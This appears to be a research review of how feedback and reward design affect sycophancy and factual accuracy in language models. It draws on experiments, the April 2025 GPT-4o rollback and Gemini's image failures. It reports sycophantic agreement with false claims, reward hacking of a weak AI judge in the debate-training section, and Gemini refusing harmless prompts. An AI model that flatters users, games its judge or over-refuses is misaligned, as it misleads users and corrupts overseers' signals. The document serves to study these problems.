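The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model from Meta, on each rubric. For every prompt, the model wrote eight answers and an AI judge scored them from 1 to 5. The training method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), converts each score into an advantage:

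advantage = (score − average score of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. Suppose two of the eight answers agree with the user and score 5, while the six corrections score 4. The agreeing answers get an advantage of +1.73 and the corrections −0.58. The advantages would be the same if the corrections had scored 1. A rubric that only slightly favours agreement can therefore have a strong effect when the eight answers are otherwise equally good.

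After 1,000 steps of training, the researchers tested each model on about 3,300 prompts written to draw out inappropriate agreement.

| Rubric given to the judge | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Emphasised the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Suppressed the value | 36.93% |

For all 20 values, the emphasised version produced more inappropriate agreement than the suppressed version, by an average of 2.95 percentage points. The gap was widest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points, and was 3.97 points for social harmony. If the direction of each gap were random and independent of the others, all 20 would go this way about once in a million times.

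The effect is consistent but modest. Rubrics that mostly told the judge to value accuracy and correction reduced inappropriate agreement by less than one point compared with the neutral rubric. The gap was 0.34 points at step 10, 1.07 at step 250 and 1.66 at step 500, and was still growing when training stopped, so a longer run might have produced a larger effect.

### Random values and a small model

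Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the experiment with 20 values drawn at random from the catalogue. Emphasising "self-expression" or "context-awareness" increased inappropriate agreement compared with the opposite rubric, while emphasising "intellectual objectivity", "clinical precision" or "data responsibility" reduced it.

The wording of the rubrics suggests why. Under "context-awareness", the judge rewarded answers that fitted the user's "evident worldview", while under "intellectual objectivity" it rewarded answers that corrected factual errors directly. The effect of adding a value to a rubric on sycophancy depends on whether the resulting criteria favour or penalise correction. The 2.95-point average comes from values the researchers picked for their risk, so it does not estimate how much sycophancy a typical company's rubrics cause.

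A value's name can also be a poor guide to its effect. The empathy rubric instructed the judge to validate the user's feelings deeply but contained nothing about endorsing false claims. Even the suppressed version of empathy, which put factual accuracy first, produced slightly more inappropriate agreement than the neutral rubric. Emphasising mentorship produced slightly less. With single values, these small differences from the neutral rubric could easily be due to chance.

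The experiment used one small model, one training method and apparently one training run per rubric. The published error bars reflect the choice of test prompts, not the variation between repeated runs. A larger model might follow subtler differences in the reward, or it might be harder to push towards false agreement because it knows more. Language models chose the values, wrote the rubrics, supplied the rewards and graded the results, so the experiment doesn't directly show how people would apply the same rubrics. People might refuse to reward an obvious falsehood that preserves social harmony, or they might fail to recognise it as false.

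### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have changed only the guidelines, kept the same raters and prompts, and trained a large language model on each resulting set of votes. Hatgis-Kessell et al. changed only the question they asked people, but their task was a driving game. He et al. and Bhattacharjee et al. trained language models, but they used AI judges and models with only 8 billion and 3 billion parameters.

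A direct test would recruit raters from one pool and randomly assign them to guidelines that ask for helpfulness, accuracy, or a fixed weighting of the two. Random assignment is better than having each person use every version, because someone who has checked the facts under one version will remember them under the next. All groups would see the same answers and have the same time and access to sources. Many of the prompts would need to contain a false belief.

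Measuring the effect on votes would take fairly few votes. If the accuracy guidelines reduced the share of votes for agreeing answers from 60% to 50%, about 400 independent votes per group would usually be enough to detect the change. Measuring the effect on a large model would take far more data and computation, because each set of guidelines would need its own preference dataset, typically with tens of thousands of comparisons, and its own training runs, preferably repeated to separate the effect of the wording from chance.

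## Ways of making feedback reward accuracy

Raters told to reward accuracy still have to work out which answer is accurate. Developers can give them evidence, collect their ratings later, or score accuracy separately from the other qualities people like. They can also leave the scoring to an automatic checker or an AI judge. The penalty on agreement that Shapira and colleagues proposed also requires developers to first find out when the user is wrong.

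### Sources that raters can check

A rater could choose more easily between the two answers about knuckles if each quoted a medical source. Like Sparrow, OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) and DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) supported their answers with passages from web pages. But a genuine quotation can mislead if the model has left out contrary evidence.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, measured how much such evidence helps. They had a language model check facts by splitting a sentence into claims, searching the web, picking out quotations, explaining its reasoning and giving a verdict. They tested this fact-checker on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini, treating the labels of high-quality human raters as correct. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for individual crowdworkers. But on the 280 sentences where it was least confident, it was right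 only 60.5% of the time, while the crowdworkers' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time.

The researchers then showed different parts of the fact-checker's output to separate groups of crowdworkers. Of nine kinds of help, only the search results and quotations, without any reasoning or verdict, significantly improved accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences. This evidence raised the crowdworkers' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the fact-checker's verdict was right and hardly changed it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised accuracy to about 86% when the verdict was right but significantly lowered it when the verdict was wrong, because people relied on the verdict too much.

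The best arrangement, which was right 91.3% of the time, used the fact-checker's verdict when it was confident and otherwise the majority vote of crowdworkers who had seen the evidence. But in a later round, crowdworkers from the same pool reached 82.7% without help, and showing them the evidence no longer made a significant difference. Showing them everything, including the verdict and its confidence, made them less accurate on the difficult sentences. Jain and colleagues attribute the change to practice. Raters may also have been more careful in the later round, since they completed about 13 sentences an hour, compared with 25 in the first.

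Developers can also require raters to look things up. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a family of open reward models, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) told annotators to use a search engine whenever a comparison involved checking facts, and to have a language model run any code. Annotators could consult AI assistants but had to make the final judgement themselves. One of the resulting models, with 8 billion parameters, matched human preferences on 70.6% of comparisons in one benchmark and picked the objectively correct answer in 75.1% in another. The best scores among eight earlier open reward models were 64.2% and 64.4%, so correctness improved more than agreement with human preferences did. The search engine may have helped, but the models also learned from 26 million comparisons, most of which AI systems had labelled or filtered.

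### Critiques and suggestions from a model

A model can also point out possible mistakes for the rater to check. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) describes CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise computer code. People who worked with it found substantially more problems than people who worked alone. They found no more than CriticGPT did by itself, but they reported fewer trivial or imaginary problems. Imaginary problems matter for training because a rater who believes one will mark down a correct answer. Developers can make a critic more thorough, but it will then raise more false alarms.

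Help from a model is most useful when the model is already right. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, selected questions on which GPT-5-mini had little confidence. People who worked alone got 28.4% of them right. Seeing the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, raised this to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points where the model's suggestion was correct and by 5.3 points, which could have been due to chance, where it was wrong.

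In another condition, the model broke each question into parts and asked people mainly about the parts it was unsure of. This improved accuracy by 25 points on questions about long passages and by 10 points on factual questions that required a web search, but it made no difference when people had to judge whether someone in a conversation was being deceptive. Xu and colleagues suspect that the parts covered what the conversation was about but not whether the speaker was honest. A rater trying to spot a subtly misleading answer could face the same difficulty.

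### Debate before a human judge

A rater who reads one persuasive answer sees only one side. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. This is meant to make a false position harder to defend, because an opponent can point out its weaknesses.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether debate between AI advisers helps people judge claims about COVID-19. Of the 68 participants, half held mainstream views about the disease and half held sceptical ones. They judged whether claims were true before and after talking to AI advisers, which could cite reference sources. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single adviser, which argued for the wrong answer about half the time, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

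That small change combines large effects in opposite directions. The published figures imply that people started out right in about 61% of sessions whether the single adviser was right or wrong, and ended up right in 84% when the adviser was right and 37% when the adviser was wrong. When people first chose correctly and the adviser then argued for the wrong answer, half changed their minds. Ordinary raters are in a similar position when a fluent answer makes a false claim and nobody argues against it.

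In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used less familiar topics, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. They recruited judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then defended opposing statements in three short turns each. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a separate group with a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

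The rise of 16 points probably overstates the benefit, because judges who started at 41.3% would have improved to 50% by tossing a coin. The final accuracies are more informative, and 57.6% is still a weak training signal. A weighted vote among several judges reached 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related claim that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that a debate corrects the broader misconception.

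Jain and colleagues found no benefit from a simpler version, in which raters read one argument that a sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate. The arguments didn't help when the fact-checker was right or hurt when it was wrong, so raters may have ignored them. These raters could already look things up for themselves and, unlike Rahman and colleagues' participants, could not question the debaters.

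These experiments measured judges' accuracy and did not train models on their verdicts. Debate is also slow. A session in the COVID-19 study took about 11 minutes, so 30,000 comparisons would take about 5,500 hours. Even a judge convinced that knuckle-cracking is harmless may still prefer the kinder answer, unless the developers ask only which answer is true.

### Ratings given after the consequences

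Customers in the simulated shop liked answers that exaggerated what a product could do, because they rated the answers before they could use the product. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, in which a language model simulates what the customer buys and whether the product meets the customer's needs. The rater sees this outcome before rating the conversation.

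An immediate rating depends on the outcome the rater expects, and an answer can raise that expectation with false promises. In hindsight simulation, the outcome does not depend on the assistant's claims about the product. A false claim may still lead the customer to buy the wrong television, but the rater then learns that it lacks the required 8K screen and gives the claim a worse rating.

Liang and colleagues measured both satisfaction and the usefulness of the assistant's advice on a scale from −1 to 1. For usefulness, the advice scored −1 if the customer bought a product without the required feature and 0 if the customer bought nothing. Otherwise, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. These are the results for Llama 2 7B, trained either against a reward model or by direct preference optimisation.

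| Training method | When the rating was given | Satisfaction | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Immediately | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Reward model | After the simulated outcome | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| Direct preference optimisation | Immediately | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Direct preference optimisation | After the simulated outcome | 0.35 | +0.18 |

An average usefulness of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something unsuitable, since no other outcome scores below zero. Hindsight made the advice useful on balance but lowered satisfaction, perhaps partly because an honest assistant sometimes has to say that no product is suitable. When the assistant's own smaller model simulated the outcomes, usefulness was still positive, at 0.12.

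The effects extended beyond shopping. Immediate feedback lowered the models' accuracy on TruthfulQA, while hindsight feedback raised it. On another test, of whether an answer contains made-up information, Llama 3 8B scored 57% before training, 50% after immediate feedback and 58% after hindsight feedback.

A language model supplied all the ratings used in training. Liang and colleagues then tested the trained models with 200 people. Each person used one of two assistants in an imaginary shop and later learned whether their purchase met the requirements. People who used the hindsight-trained assistant were significantly more satisfied after learning the outcome and regretted fewer purchases.

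The researchers also derive how much a rater can miss by seeing only the first N steps of what follows. If each later step counts γ times as much as the one before, and the reward at any step varies by at most R, then ignoring the rest changes the difference in value between two policies by no more than

γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, the limit is 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50. But some falsehoods have no consequences that a user would notice. Someone who stops cracking their knuckles because of answer A may never regret it, so the false claim could get a good rating even in hindsight. The simulation must also include the relevant facts. In the shop, these came from a table of product details, but most questions have no such table.

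### Separate scores for accuracy and style

Developers can ask raters to score accuracy separately, so that warmth does not affect the score. They must then decide how to combine the scores. In a weighted total, enough warmth can make up for a false claim, as it did under one of the rubrics applied to the knuckle answers. Developers could instead require each answer to pass an accuracy test before its style counts. Answer A, with an accuracy score of 2 out of 10, would then lose, however kind it was.

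When raters score accuracy and another quality on the same form, one judgement can affect the other. Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, for example, were more likely to mark irrelevant answers as factually wrong. Different people could give the two scores, and those judging accuracy could see only a list of claims and the evidence for each. Tone would then have less influence on the accuracy scores, but the raters would miss misleading impressions created by the order or emphasis of true statements.

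### Preference pairs ranked by fact-checking

An automatic fact-checker can do the same job on a much larger scale. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and the fact-checker splits each one into claims and looks for evidence for each claim. The answer with the larger share of supported claims becomes the preferred one in a training pair. Tian and colleagues introduced this method in 2023, using direct preference optimisation to train on the pairs. In 2024, FLAME applied a similar approach to prompts that call for facts and kept ordinary preference training for the rest.

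Scoring answers by their share of supported claims can discourage detail. Suppose one answer makes three claims, all supported, and another makes twelve, of which eleven are supported. The first scores 100% and the second 92%, so training favours the short answer even though it contains eight fewer supported claims. Subtracting unsupported claims from supported ones would give 3 and 10 points and favour the long answer. The better rule depends on how much harm the unsupported claim could do, which a fact-checker cannot decide.

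The ranking's accuracy depends on the fact-checker. Jain and colleagues' fact-checker was more accurate overall than individual crowdworkers, but it was right only about 60% of the time on the sentences where its confidence was lowest. Developers could leave these claims out of the training pairs or have people check them. Leaving them out would avoid many wrong labels, but the model would get less feedback on the questions where errors are hardest to spot.

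### Rewards from exact answers and tests

For some tasks, developers can check the result directly. A mathematics problem has a known answer, and a program can be run against tests. A rule or a language model compares the result with the reference and gives a reward, usually 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Wen and colleagues' programming model became more accurate when trained with this kind of reward.

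Even comparing an answer with a reference can go wrong, because the same answer can take many forms. For *VerifyBench*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) collected 2,000 answers to questions in mathematics, logic and general reasoning, half of them correct. At least two people checked every answer, and a third settled disagreements. A widely used rule-based checker classified 67% of the answers correctly. The best language models reached about 96%, but no system exceeded 88% on a harder set of answers that models had disagreed about. Some systems rejected a correct list because its items were in a different order, or a correct formula because it was not simplified.

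Much of the checkers' accuracy came from having reference answers. Without them, the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, an open model, fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, and most of the other models lost between 5 and 18 percentage points. The researchers also used several checkers to train a small model on mathematics. Better checkers produced larger gains, and a poor one could make the model worse.

This kind of reward works for only some of the questions people ask. Yan and colleagues excluded proofs and open-ended questions because they had no short answer to compare. A correct result can also come with a false explanation. If the reference answer for the knuckle prompt is only that cracking knuckles does not cause arthritis, an answer with an invented reason would earn the same reward as one that correctly mentions gas in the joint fluid.

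### Rewards for "I don't know"

With 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a model should always guess, because a wrong answer costs nothing. A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one −3 and "I don't know" 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

This is positive only when p is above 0.75, so the model should answer when it is more than 75% confident and otherwise abstain. With a penalty of c points, the threshold is c / (c + 1). A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%.

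Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It is 90% confident on half of them and 60% confident on the rest, and these estimates are accurate.

| What the model does | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score without penalty | Score with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 75 | 25 | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| Answers only when 90% confident | 45 | 5 | 50 | 45 | 30 |

The penalty reduces the share of given answers that are wrong from 25% to 10%. It also leaves half the questions unanswered, including 30 that the model would have got right. Whether this is worth it depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do. Someone asking about a medicine's dose may want a higher threshold than someone looking for pub quiz ideas.

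The rule also depends on good estimates of confidence. A model that is 80% confident but right only half the time will keep answering and lose an average of 1 point per question. Training on many such questions could correct this overconfidence if the developers know the right answers.

The rule can fail completely when human raters miss errors. Suppose raters notice a fifth of wrong answers and reward the rest as if they were right. A wrong answer then earns an average of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−3) = 0.2 points, so guessing earns more than abstaining even when the model is certain to be wrong. A fifth is realistic, since Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers marked about a fifth as many answers factually wrong as the researchers did. A penalty of 19 would restore the 75% threshold, but each correct answer that a rater mistook for an error would then cancel the reward for 19 other correct answers.

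### AI judges and written principles

An AI judge can score answers without a reference answer to compare them with, and far more cheaply than a person can. In Constitutional AI, a judge that knew the facts would choose answer B if it were given a principle that favours correcting false medical claims. But some rubrics have led AI judges to reward agreement, and a judge may change its verdict under pressure.

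Another problem is that the model learns during training what the judge wrongly accepts. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems. The judge was a weaker model, Flash Lite, which did not see the reference answers. The trained model's accuracy rose at first and then fell, while the judge's scores kept rising.

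The researchers then added a critic, another copy of the model being trained, which argued that each solution was wrong. The judge read the criticism and voted eight times on each solution. If the judge accepted the solution in a share r of the votes, its writer received a reward of r and the critic received 1 − r, so each gained only at the other's expense. The table gives the peak accuracy on problems not used in training.

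| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| AI judge | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Exact reference answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the reference answers. The model also stayed near its peak accuracy for much longer. This matters because developers without reference answers cannot tell when accuracy has started to fall and training should stop. The benefit depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, critics wrote ever longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge was biased towards length. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a short limit also prevents critics from explaining a complicated mistake properly.

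This experiment concerned mathematics, where a criticism can point to a particular faulty step. Carro and colleagues found less encouraging results in other subjects. When AI judges read debates about science and technology, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although chance could explain the fall. Most of the AI judges improved much less than people did. Some already knew most of the answers, so they had little room to improve.

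People still write the principles for these systems, choose which model will apply them, and supply the labels that developers use to train AI judges and test their accuracy. For example, before judging a new comparison, Liu and colleagues' AI labellers read similar ones that people had already labelled. A judge trained on human labels can reproduce the raters' mistakes on millions of further examples.

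### Where the knowledge of the truth comes from

A sceptic could argue that these methods work because they depend less on human preference. Reference answers made the largest difference for the AI judges in *VerifyBench*, and exact answers gave the highest accuracy in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. Hindsight feedback worked in a shop where a table recorded which products had the required feature. On this view, the model learns to prefer the truth because developers find it by other means and then reward it, not because of people's ratings.

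The evidence supports much of this, but some methods improved accuracy without an outside answer. Kenton and colleagues did not use the reference answers when they trained the model with a critic. The human judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment based their decisions only on the debaters' arguments. The gains were modest in both cases, and in mathematics a judge can check many of the steps itself.

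A defender of human feedback can also reply that somebody has to decide which checker to trust. *VerifyBench* measured how reliable each checker was against people's judgements of which answers were correct. Jain and colleagues measured their fact-checker against labels from raters. Training also depends on developers' judgements about which websites count as reliable, how serious an error must be before it matters, and whether the penalty for a wrong answer should be 1 point or 9.

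The reply is correct, but it concerns a different kind of feedback. People choose a fact-checker by testing which one gets known cases right, whereas a rater comparing two answers may choose the nicer one. Developers can have several people carefully examine a few thousand test cases, but they could not do this for every comparison used in training. The user's feelings are also less likely to influence a choice between two fact-checkers than a choice between two answers.

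Social preferences can still enter at this stage. A company might reject an accurate checker because its verdicts on political claims offend customers, or choose sources that share the company's assumptions. People can also only test a checker on questions they can settle. If it does well on those, they have some reason to trust it on harder ones, but they won't notice an error that they share with the checker, and training will reward it.

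## Deployed systems: where approval and accuracy came apart

Developers of public chatbots combine several kinds of feedback, and each update can change the balance between them. In April 2025 OpenAI changed that balance in GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the new version within days because its answers were too sycophantic. OpenAI later described how it had trained and tested that version in enough detail for outsiders to reconstruct much of what happened.

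### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI usually tests many small changes to a model separately, combines the promising ones and evaluates the result. The April update combined changes to how the model used feedback, more recent data and memory (the feature that lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations). It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

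The rollout of the new version of ChatGPT began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. When one user asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. That example comes from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that included interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

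By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May gave an early assessment that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI believed that the combined changes had weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check".

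### How a new reward can outweigh an old one

OpenAI has not published the weights of its reward signals, but invented numbers for the knuckle prompt show how such a shift could work. Suppose the primary signal scores the correction 0.6 points above the agreeing answer, while the thumbs signal scores the agreeing answer 1.2 points above the correction. If the thumbs signal has weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the agreeing answer leads by

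1.2w − 0.6(1 − w) = 1.8w − 0.6

The lead is positive when w exceeds one third. The table uses Shapira and colleagues' formula with β = 5 and a base policy that agrees 30% of the time.

| Weight on thumbs | Lead of the agreeing answer | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.60 | 2% |
| 20% | −0.24 | 11% |
| 40% | +0.12 | 44% |

The primary signal favours the correction as strongly in the last row as in the first, but it has less influence on the total, so agreement becomes more common.

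If OpenAI's diagnosis is right, one form of feedback favoured agreement, which other reward signals had previously limited. The episode is therefore evidence against rewarding users' approval too heavily, but not against training on rewards in general. OpenAI still considers thumbs ratings useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is more ambiguous, because the person who asked the question may have liked the answer without knowing whether it was true.

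However, the restored version, from late March, was already somewhat sycophantic, which the changes made in April cannot explain. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back no further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

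### Why the tests did not prevent the launch

Before the launch, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test prompts, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Four employees told the newspaper that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

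The A/B tests were a poor check on the new reward because they measured much the same thing. OpenAI lists thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns as A/B measures. A model that has learned to earn more thumbs-up ratings should do well on these tests even if its answers are no more accurate. OpenAI had no launch test specifically for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

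Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. According to the company, hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. Three employees described a clearer warning to the newspaper, saying that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy.

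OpenAI launched the update despite testers' doubts because users liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and would block launches over problems such as hallucination or deception even when A/B results looked good.

OpenAI planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight, which could help when a user eventually discovers that an answer was wrong, as in the hindsight experiments. It did not commit in either of its two statements to giving up thumbs ratings as a reward.

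The company also still had commercial reasons to please users. Some users complained that GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was colder. In October the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. This is evidence that the company was under pressure, but it doesn't show that the company changed its rewards in response.

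### What part raters played

In the GPT-4o update, ordinary users rated answers by clicking the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI says that people also wrote some of the example answers its models imitate before reinforcement learning, but it does not say who or what produced the primary reward signal. That signal may have come from paid raters following guidelines, an AI judge applying written rules, or a mixture of sources. Its restraint on sycophancy is therefore not necessarily evidence that paid raters valued accuracy.

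OpenAI's explanation is plausible but has not been publicly tested. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside the company blamed the problem on giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Their account matches the official one, but it comes from the same organisation and may rest on the same analysis.

Testing the changes one at a time could also have missed the problem, because each change could have looked harmless alone if sycophancy arose from a combination. Three changes allow eight possible models, and testing the unchanged model and each change separately covers only four. To isolate the effect of the thumbs reward, OpenAI would have to train the same model again without it and compare how often each version endorsed false beliefs. OpenAI reports no such experiment in either statement.

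### Gemini's inaccurate historical images

In February 2024, Google paused its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate images of people, three weeks after launching the feature. Some images were historically inaccurate, such as those of racially diverse Nazis. Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, explained the failure in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*.

Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because users worldwide might ask for a picture of football players or someone walking a dog. The tuning failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model also became much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

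Varying people's ethnicity doesn't make an image of someone walking a dog less accurate, but it can make an image of German soldiers of the 1930s historically wrong. Google's aim was also partly a response to earlier distortions. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* describes criticism of image generators that rarely showed women as doctors, lawyers or judges, and the measures developers introduced in response to increase diversity. Some of these measures corrected one inaccuracy but introduced another.

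Raghavan does not say what the tuning involved or mention raters. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* reported that Gemini rewrote users' prompts to make the images more diverse. An article in the AI Incident Database says Gemini apparently added terms such as "South Asian" to prompts before passing them to the image generator, but this account rests partly on an X user's claim that they got Gemini to explain the system.

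If those reports are right, a rule Google wrote could have caused the historical errors even if no rater preferred inaccurate pictures. Ratings may have contributed to the excessive caution, but Google has not said so. The case is weak evidence about the effects of human feedback, though it is good evidence that a social aim can override accuracy in a public product.

For a later image generator, Google had raters judge several qualities separately, including overall preference, visual appeal and how well an image matched its prompt. *Imagen 3* gives the reason as avoiding "conflation in raters' judgments". An attractive but historically false picture could then score well on appeal and badly on the match, provided that raters knew the history and counted the error as a mismatch. The raters were evaluating the finished model, so their scores do not show what Google rewarded during training.

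### Sycophancy in newer models

OpenAI says that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two thirds compared with GPT-4o, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set*, from the benchmark-tracking site Wizwand, lists sycophancy scores on a fixed set of prompts: 14.5 for GPT-4o, 5.2 for GPT-5's main version and 4 for its reasoning version. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* lists preliminary measurements with real users, in which the rate of sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. Without the starting rate, these percentages do not show how often GPT-5 still agreed when it should not have.

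The results for 2026 models are less precise but point the same way. Anthropic reports markedly less sycophancy and hallucination in Claude Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more "wet blanket" responses, its term for those that are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Measuring both faults is useful because a model could reduce its sycophancy score by disagreeing more often, including with users who are right.

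OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. None of the seven main findings in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concerns sycophancy or factual accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers a related problem, emotional reliance, using long conversations with simulated users who try to draw out bad responses. A larger share of Astra's messages complied with OpenAI's safety policies than of its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's, but this does not measure how often the model corrected a user's mistake.

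Outside researchers have found improvements too. Digital Trends describes a study involving the City University of New York and King's College London in which GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found that GPT-5.6 Sol reinforced possible delusions less often and was less likely to encourage unhealthy reliance on the chatbot. Both findings concern vulnerable users, and the improvements may not extend to ordinary factual disputes.

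UNESCO and University College London found that many models recalled facts about climate change well but quickly abandoned them when users objected. TechRadar's *I tried lying to ChatGPT and Gemini, claiming to be an expert* reports this finding alongside an informal test in which one of its journalists made false climate claims to free chatbots, sometimes pretending to be an expert or citing an invented study.

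ChatGPT at first called some of the false claims fair or partly right, but it kept to the scientific consensus and became firmer as the journalist persisted. When the journalist switched to emotional appeals and threatened to leave, ChatGPT apologised for being too defensive and said the claims had merit, though it did not fully concede. One person's conversations cannot show how common this is, but they do show that a model can keep its conclusion while giving a false claim too much credit. Counting only abandoned answers would miss this form of agreement.

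### Agreement that comes from the user's profile

A chatbot can also become more sycophantic without further training. Many assistants place information about the user, or parts of earlier conversations, before each new question. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how this affects 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. They used 3,298 prompts, each written to get a model to agree with a particular fictional user.

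When given no personal information, the models agreed inappropriately at rates from 0.18% to 47.88%. On average, the models agreed inappropriately on 34% of prompts from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% of prompts from users who seemed open to it.

The researchers then placed different texts before the same prompts. Some were one-paragraph profiles of the fictional user, and others were conversations of about 32,000 tokens. The technical conversation consisted of unrelated questions and answers about science, mathematics and coding.

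| Text before the prompt | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Profile of the user | +6.97 points |
| Profile, then a conversation with the same user | +3.53 |
| Profile, then the technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Technical conversation only | −1.45 |

A profile of someone else made little difference, so extra text of the same kind is not enough to produce the effect. But personal conversations increased agreement even when they came from a different fictional user. The profile had less effect when a long conversation separated it from the prompt, perhaps because the model gave less weight to distant text or because the conversation already contained similar information.

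The added context caused these increases. Each model answered the same prompts with and without it, and nobody rated the answers or adjusted the model in between. Training may still determine how strongly a model reacts to a profile. All 14 models became more sycophantic, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The experiment cannot show which part of each company's training produced this difference.

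The size of the effect in ordinary use is also unknown. The users were fictional, the prompts were designed to provoke agreement, and the profiles were explicit, whereas a real assistant's memory may be patchy or wrong. Even so, the result makes complaints about deployed chatbots harder to interpret, because a user who gets a flattering answer from ChatGPT cannot tell whether it reflects the reward used in training or what the system has stored about them. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

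### Factual accuracy and honesty in newer models

Developers measure factual accuracy and honesty in several ways, and the results are not interchangeable. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, separates truthfulness, which means asserting only what the model believes, from calibration. A model can be truthful in this sense and still be wrong if it believes something false. The summary treats not creating false impressions, for example through framing, as a further requirement. It reports that Mythos Preview had the best results of any Claude model tested on nearly every honesty measure.

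To test factual accuracy, OpenAI uses real ChatGPT conversations in which users of earlier models reported a factual error. It checks whether the new model's answer contains any error and whether it repeats the reported one. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat the reported ones. The Next Web (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2%.

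In *GPT 5.5*, a commentary on an earlier system card, the blogger thezvi points out that testing on existing failures should give any new model a small advantage. Suppose two models each get 10% of prompts wrong, independently of each other, and the older one always repeats its mistakes. On a test built only from the older model's errors, the older model would fail every time and the newer one only 10% of the time, although they are equally accurate. Real models do not always repeat their errors, so the advantage would be smaller in practice.

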